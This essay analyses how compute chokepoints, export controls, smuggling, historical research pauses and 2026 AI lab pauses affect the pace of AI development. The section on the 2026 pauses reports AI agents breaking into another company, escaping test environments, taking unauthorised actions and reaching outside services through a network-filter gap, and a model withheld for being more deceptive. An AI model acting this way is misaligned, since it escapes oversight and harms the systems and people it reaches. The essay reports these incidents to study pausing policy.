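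A developer can stop only its own work, but a cloud provider can refuse to rent the chips that developer gives up to a rival, and it can act against several developers at once. CoreWeave states in its *2025 Annual Report* that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud. Providers could also check who their customers are and refuse training runs above a certain size, one of the measures Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

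But a provider that did this alone would be stopping unilaterally, and its customers could look for chips elsewhere. It would also lose a lot of money. SpaceX earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mixed motives because they are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and competitors. Anthropic warns its shareholders that these companies could put their own compute needs first. If Google cut off Anthropic and gave the chips to DeepMind, AI development would continue at DeepMind.

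A chip maker cannot switch off chips it has already sold unless it built in a way to do so, but it can refuse to sell more. A refusal would soon matter because the field is growing so fast. A developer that had expected to quadruple its compute in a year would end the year with a quarter of what it had planned, and its research would run at about half the planned speed. But if only Nvidia refused, companies that design their own chips, above all Google, would gain an advantage.

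Chip factories are in the strongest position because, as Barnett points out, a handful of them make virtually all high-end AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. If it refused to make AI chips, these customers would have almost no other supplier for several years. TSMC may be the only company that could slow nearly every frontier developer by stopping alone, but it would lose a large part of its business, and several governments would probably try to prevent it. Governments can use the same bottleneck through export rules or an agreement to monitor chips.

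### Why the same model needs less compute each year

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, weakens this hold over AI development. Barnett's range for the yearly fall in compute needed, 3-fold to 60-fold, leads to very different futures. If a training run needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls r-fold each year, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C₀/rᵗ

An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one such chip about 7,900 years.

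| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day run after two years | Time until the run needs 1% of today's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Never |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 290 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 | 1.1 years |

At the June price in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the chips for this run would cost roughly $370 million today. After two years of 10-fold annual progress, the chips needed would cost under $4 million, which many universities could afford. At the 60-fold rate, they would fit in a single server. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

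The formula describes how little computing power someone needs to repeat what is possible today. A developer that still had its 29,000 chips could use the better methods too, and would be far ahead of the one with 290. Algorithmic progress is therefore a greater problem for someone trying to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading than for someone trying to slow the frontier. The rate of progress is likely to change if large developers stop, since they find many of the new methods.

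### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get one large cluster might combine several smaller ones, but sending data between them can slow training. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and all the groups combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of adjustments takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, while the computation for that step might take ten seconds.

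Distributed training reduces this problem by combining the results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites merge their copies. With 500 steps between merges, the chips in this example would work for 83 minutes and wait for 27, leaving them idle about a quarter of the time. Compressing the data before sending it can shorten the wait.

Companies have trained single models across several sites at very different scales. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres joined by its own fast network. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the ordinary internet. It used up to 112 H100 chips on three continents, which spent about 83% of their time computing. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so this early demonstration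 is weak evidence of whether the method would work for a frontier model.

Training across sites causes other problems besides waiting. The copies drift apart between merges, so the model may learn less from the same number of operations. Each site normally also needs enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires. With common methods, that is about 16 bytes for each weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s. Barnett suggests that a government could exploit this requirement by limiting the memory of clusters it doesn't monitor. SpaceX's difficulties with Colossus 1 show that connecting sites can be hard even for a company that owns all of them.

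Distributed training makes small batches of released compute more useful to a rival, and it would help customers get around a single provider's refusal. A frontier run would still take tens of thousands of chips, which someone would have to buy or rent.

Small lots of chips are useful even without distributed training, because most research compute goes to experiments, and many of those fit on a modest cluster. A rival could therefore use a few thousand released chips as soon as its software ran on them. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100s could perform dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI had more than that in 2025 and still planned to triple its spending on compute. A follower with 290 chips might eventually repeat today's 10²⁶-operation run, but it could try far fewer new ideas than a developer with a million. Withholding chips therefore also slows the search for methods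 that need fewer chips.

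## Export controls on chips, models and know-how

A government can forbid its own companies to supply a laboratory in another country, even though it cannot order that laboratory to stop training models. Export controls do this by requiring a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's computing power, which also limits how much work could move there if an American developer were halted.

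### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the American list of export-controlled items. It covers advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that performance thresholds determine which products fall under these codes. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

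Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a law that applied only to goods leaving American ports would not cover most of them. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US controls to foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. The few manufacturers able to make such chips comply because they need that equipment and their American customers.

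Export controls apply to shipments, and governments find it much harder to control what happens afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the rules rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and block access through cloud services. The rules provide no means of doing any of this.

### What the United States lets China buy

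The October 2022 rule set one limit on a chip's speed and another on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed but had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. BIS closed that gap a year later, so Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Trump administration reversed that decision three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China then restricted H20 imports.

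In December 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for sale there. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

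*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a senior US official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese policy was one reason. Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. This conflicted with American conditions requiring Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

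Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those sales would be about 80,000 H200s.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent many of the chips they could not buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access, through a Japanese cloud company, to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are more than twice as fast as H200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and ByteDance also used more than 2,000 B200s in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*).

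Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce a new set of worldwide licensing rules, leaving doubt about which older requirements still applied. A year later BIS (2026) issued guidance that sellers still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. Quartz (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023.

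In August 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials began studying how Chinese developers rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by November Nvidia had set its foreign cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Chinese companies hurried to rent more chips before the rules tightened, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

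A new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, enough for many experiments but far too few for a frontier training run. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a developer that rented just under the limit at each of several linked sites to train one model would still exceed it.

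The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their chips are already abroad, so BIS can pressure them mainly by cutting off new supplies.

The rule's origin suggests that American policy could change again. The Commerce Department's press release said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. McGuire told The Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted publishing it "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

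### Smuggling

Smugglers usually send chips to a company in a third country, which forwards them to China. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

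Trade statistics also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first adds up known allegations and adjusts for undetected cases, assuming that investigators find 10% to 80% of the total. The second multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales. The central results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a similarly wide range.

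Combining Epoch AI's figures with an estimate in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough total for the compute available to Chinese companies around the end of 2025.

| How Chinese companies got the compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggling | About 0.66 million |
| Renting abroad | About 0.67 to 1 million |
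| Total | About 2.5 to 2.9 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies needed, and reached about 2.8 million. If these numbers are right, more than half of the compute came through smuggling or renting. If research speed also rises with the square root of compute, Chinese research would have run at about two thirds of its actual speed without smuggling or renting.

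Enforcement can still make smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million in 2026. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, in a Shanghai data centre.

### The first controls on model weights

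In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights. It also sorted countries into three tiers. Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country that adopted similar chip controls could import up to twice as many.

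Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, as Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains. The Trump administration announced that month that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS formally removed weights from the list in November 2026. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the withdrawal left the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, intact. So the government could still control a model without a general rule on weights.

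### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to block shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls an order of this breadth unprecedented.

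Anthropic responded to a government order about foreigners by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, probably because an online service cannot easily check every customer's nationality. The government did not publish its reasons for the order. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but it considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

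In late June the department allowed selected partners access. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

The episode shows that the US government can take a company's best models off the market almost immediately, without a new law or a public explanation. It needed only Anthropic's compliance, which it could expect because the company's offices, staff and main suppliers are within the government's reach. However, the order restricted access to two models and did not forbid Anthropic to train another. It would have slowed that work somewhat, because Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use the company's best models. If the order had lasted for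 months, some of those researchers might have left.

The government's power over foreign developers was much weaker. The letter could cut off a customer in Paris from Claude, but it could not stop that customer from switching to a Chinese model. It also did not apply to Moonshot, which published Kimi K3 the following month. Using the power has also given foreign governments and companies more reason to want models that Washington cannot switch off.

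### Controls on what people know

US export law also applies to knowledge. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, published information or, in most cases, basic university research. The controls cover much of the technology for designing and making advanced chips, but not most methods for training AI models. A Chinese researcher can therefore usually learn those methods at an American laboratory and go home without breaking export rules, though trade secret law still protects the laboratory's confidential information.

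The US has gone further for chipmaking. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they bring no American equipment or documents. A similar rule for AI research would restrict the movement of tacit knowledge much more directly than a control on files.

But controlling AI methods could badly disrupt American laboratories. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. Some have since become Americans or permanent residents, but a strict deemed-export rule would prevent many of the others from doing their jobs. Any who moved to China as a result would take what they had learned with them.

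China has tried to keep its AI experts at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions make it harder for foreign companies to recruit these people, but they also keep Chinese researchers from learning at foreign conferences and laboratories.

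On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models on foreign servers but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

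These exemptions still allow Chinese developers to publish weights and methods, which is the main way Chinese progress reaches other countries. But the Chinese government might be able to delay a new model's publication by delaying its licence. If a Chinese developer shut down, the government could also use the controls to keep a foreign company from buying its unpublished models.

### Do controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

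Critics of the American controls argue that they push China to build its own industry sooner. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented others and developed more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. It also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls had hindered innovation. In that study, the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. In the year to early 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

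Research spending and patents measure effort, though, and Chinese companies still produce far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million, about 25 times as much. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output also depends partly on foreign supplies. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and much of its production in 2026 uses old stocks or smuggled memory.

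Controls on chipmaking equipment explain much of this gap. Huawei's manufacturing partner lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that to remain true until at least 2030. China also makes too little high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

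The shortage has affected Chinese developers too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek later used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, according to a Reuters report discussed in Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But "training" can mean anything from full pre-training to a much smaller later stage, so the report does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

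Selling more chips also seems unlikely to weaken China's wish for self-sufficiency. The think tank IFP argues that Beijing would support domestic chips whatever the US did, so American sales would add to China's compute without replacing local production. Since 2025, China has restricted both the H20 and the H200 after the US agreed to sell them, which fits this view. The controls have probably strengthened China's efforts to make its own chips, but they have also withheld the equipment it would need to succeed quickly. The evidence suggests that controls will delay China's progress for the rest of this decade, but it is much weaker for the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines.

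The US has nevertheless gained only a small lead in models from its large lead in compute. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China, yet most estimates put Chinese models between a few months and a year behind. Learning from the leader can explain this. In Gan's 12-month example, the follower is six months behind and makes only a fifth of its progress through its own research. If controls halve its compute, its own research slows by about 29%, but it can still learn from the leader while the leader keeps going, so its lag settles at about 6.5 months. If the leader then halts, the follower needs 14.6 months to catch up instead of 12. Chip controls may therefore seem to achieve little during a race but matter more if the leader stops.

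Export controls do nothing to slow the country that imposes them, and may speed it up. Chip factories have limited capacity, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China may go to an American developer instead. The January 2026 rule requires that sales to China do not reduce supplies for American customers. A government that wants to use the time gained for safety research would also have to restrain its own developers.

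Controls can also make it harder to limit AI later. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no financial or supply records, so inspectors could struggle to find them. If China builds a separate chip industry, governments that want to track new AI chips will have more factories to monitor.

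## What stopping alone has achieved

Export controls restrict developers in other countries. A scientist, company or government that only holds back its own work can't restrict anyone else, but several have held back anyway. Three cases from physics and biology lasted long enough to show some of the consequences. The AI pauses of 2026 were much shorter, so they are better evidence of what companies will agree to stop than of where the work goes when they stop.

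### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released more than one new neutron, and he feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for these neutrons, and suggested that physicists might keep such results to themselves. Joliot-Curie did not answer, and on 18 March his team reported in *Nature* that it had found the neutrons.

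Szilard and Enrico Fermi had made the same discovery at Columbia University. They sent their papers to an American journal but asked it not to print them yet, although Fermi disliked the idea. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), the physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris asking the French to hold back too, and British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. Two days later, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

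Szilard delayed only his own results, by about a month. The leakage rate was zero, because the French were already doing the work and none of it moved from New York to Paris. The attempt still failed because one capable team refused to join.

Secrecy worked better once the war had changed other physicists' minds, and in 1940 American journals agreed to hold back papers on uranium. Szilard also withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons and so suits reactors. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and judged it unsuitable. The German programme came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected impurities but thought purer graphite would cost too much.

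The silence also aroused suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### Limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing and share. An American team had first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, so the leading country was restricting itself. Scientists could still create new lines with money from companies, charities or states.

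Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted papers citing the field's founding papers and compared the output of American and foreign scientists before and after the policy. To allow for wider changes in American biology, they used RNA interference as a comparison. This method of switching off genes also grew out of work published in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

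In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. "Growing Stem Cells", a 2012 paper, estimates that American research in the field then fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Research then recovered, mainly because of scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners. The policy therefore seems to have delayed much of the work and changed who did it. In 2004 a Harvard team used private money to create 17 new cell lines, which it shared with other researchers, and California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. President Obama removed the limits in 2009.

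We cannot calculate the leakage rate from the study, because it measures American research only relative to research abroad. Suppose that, without the policy, each side would have published 100 papers. If American output fell to 62 and foreign output stayed at 100, the relative fall would be 38% with no leakage. If American output fell to 70 and foreign output rose to 113, the relative fall would still be 38%, but the leakage rate would be 43%. At least one prominent researcher, Roger Pedersen, did move. He left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001, while the government was still deciding what to fund.

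### The pause on risky virus experiments

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Scientists had argued about such "gain-of-function" research since 2011, when two teams adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets. The government acted after a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily.

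Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The two bird flu teams waited even longer for approval. One of them worked in Rotterdam with American funding, so the pause delayed research in a country whose government had not joined it.

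This work was harder to move than stem cell research because it needs high-security laboratories and few governments pay for it. Nobody seems to have measured whether laboratories with other funding did more of it, so we don't know how much of the work moved. No other major government appears to have announced a similar pause.

The definition of the paused research was also open to dispute. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments that EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, was planning with a laboratory in Wuhan. Critics later challenged that decision. AI companies face a similar problem when they decide which training runs a pause covers.

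In all three cases, the outcome depended mostly on whether others could do the work and fund it. Frontier AI is more like fission research in 1939 than virus research in 2014, because several well-funded teams are already working on the same problems.

### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work more than once in 2026. They kept their staff, chips and products throughout.

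| Company and date | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Two weeks, longer for some work | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training and testing of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
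| OpenAI, from late September | No end date | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Pre-training of its next model | Other research |

OpenAI's summer pause began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored more limited access fairly quickly. On 7 August it added that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow development of such a model until the company had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

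OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many computing jobs were still on hold on 18 August. But it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after the warning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for similar developments elsewhere.

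The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If monitored inference makes up half of OpenAI's research compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, research will run about 5% slower, a loss of about 17 days over a year.

Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). About two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had itself paused some training for several weeks. Its models had also escaped from tests, and in one case Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

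Anthropic had its own reasons to pause, and it may have done so before OpenAI published the details of its own pause. Some people in the industry credited the employees' July petition, which both companies had endorsed. The timing fits all of these explanations, as well as the possibility that OpenAI's pause prompted Anthropic's.

OpenAI's next pause began after an incident on 20 September. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent that was supposed to look up information used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to reach a public chatbot outside the company. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI abandoned that training run, losing some completed work as well as time, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model within its task.

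OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

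During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Research continued after OpenAI withheld the model, and the company released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

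Of the two, only Anthropic stopped training before something went wrong. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had moved its next pre-training run from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

There are no public reports that researchers left because of any of these pauses, or that rivals took over chips or sped up in response. The best-known resignation of the period, Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic, was a protest against racing, as Axios reported.

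This does not show that a longer pause would be equally harmless to a company. An 11-day stop ends before most people could change jobs, and cloud contracts run for far longer. It is also too short for anyone to detect in the field's overall progress. In the earlier example of pooled effort, if a laboratory that supplied a third of the field's work stopped completely for 11 days, it would delay everyone by about two days with no leakage, and by less than a day with 60% leakage.

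### How much time Anthropic's delay bought

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland reports a median delay of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

Almost all of the difference comes from Anthropic's own continuing research. Its staff can still improve existing models and develop better methods, so they know more when they start the delayed run in January. The estimate is evidence that halting one stage of development does little while the other stages continue. It is not evidence of leakage, because it would be just as small if no researcher or chip moved to a rival.

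Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but he and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose customers if its model arrives six weeks late, even if the field reaches dangerous capabilities only two days later. The estimate also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic sought, better protection for its next model.

Another Anthropic commitment could have a larger effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

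This wait is a third as long as the delay to pre-training, but it interrupts the process that makes takeoff fast, in which each new model helps researchers build the next. The delays can add up over several generations of models. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

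Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, so the estimate of two and four weeks describes what could happen if the company continued, not what it has achieved. If its closest rivals did not wait, one of them might reach the milestones first, which would shorten the delay to the field. The other developers' speed would then matter, as it does in Gan's models.

### Whether a lone pause persuades others

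A pause that gains only days may still be worthwhile if it changes what rivals or governments do. Supporters argue that a pause makes a developer's concern more credible by requiring a sacrifice, tests whether rivals will keep their promises, and can prompt governments to act.

A company that warns of danger while working at full speed gives others a reason to doubt it. Stopping is more convincing because it costs money. Let c be the cost of a pause to the company, B the value of the good publicity, and S the value it places on the added safety. A company that does not believe its own warnings gains only B, so it will pause only if B is greater than c. A company that believes them will pause if B + S is greater than c. A pause therefore separates the two only if:

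B < c < B + S

Suppose that good publicity is worth $1 billion and a sincere company values the added safety at $3 billion. If a pause leaves research chips idle for six weeks at a cost of $2.2 billion, the earlier estimate for Anthropic, only a sincere company would pause, so the pause would be a credible signal. If the company keeps its chips busy with other research and the pause costs only $300 million, an insincere company would pause too, and outsiders would learn nothing about a company's motives. These values are invented, but they show why a less disruptive pause is less persuasive.

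Supporters also argue that a lone pause can test rivals' promises. Altman and Demis Hassabis have both suggested in the past that they would stop if others did, and Anthropic has made a similar conditional offer. If every company waits for the others, nobody stops, even if they all mean what they say. One company could break this deadlock by pausing for three months and letting outsiders verify the pause. Rivals would then have to follow or explain why they had not. However, the company that paused might lose its lead.

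Governments may also take a company's warning more seriously when the company loses money by acting on it. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release in April, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, reportedly called for a German AI safety institute. Lifland favours a pause in AI research partly to signal seriousness to China, and he would end it if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

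Critics reply that a company can do this only once. If it stops for long enough to lose its position and nobody follows, its next pause will matter much less to the field. OpenAI has shown that a company can repeat short pauses, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again. But rivals may come to see such pauses as routine maintenance, which they have no reason to copy.

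Others may also interpret a pause as marketing. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pre-training one set of models and moved its compute to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, and a third thought Anthropic would not risk its reputation for so small a gain. Both replies give reasonable grounds for believing Amodei, but outsiders cannot yet check his claim.

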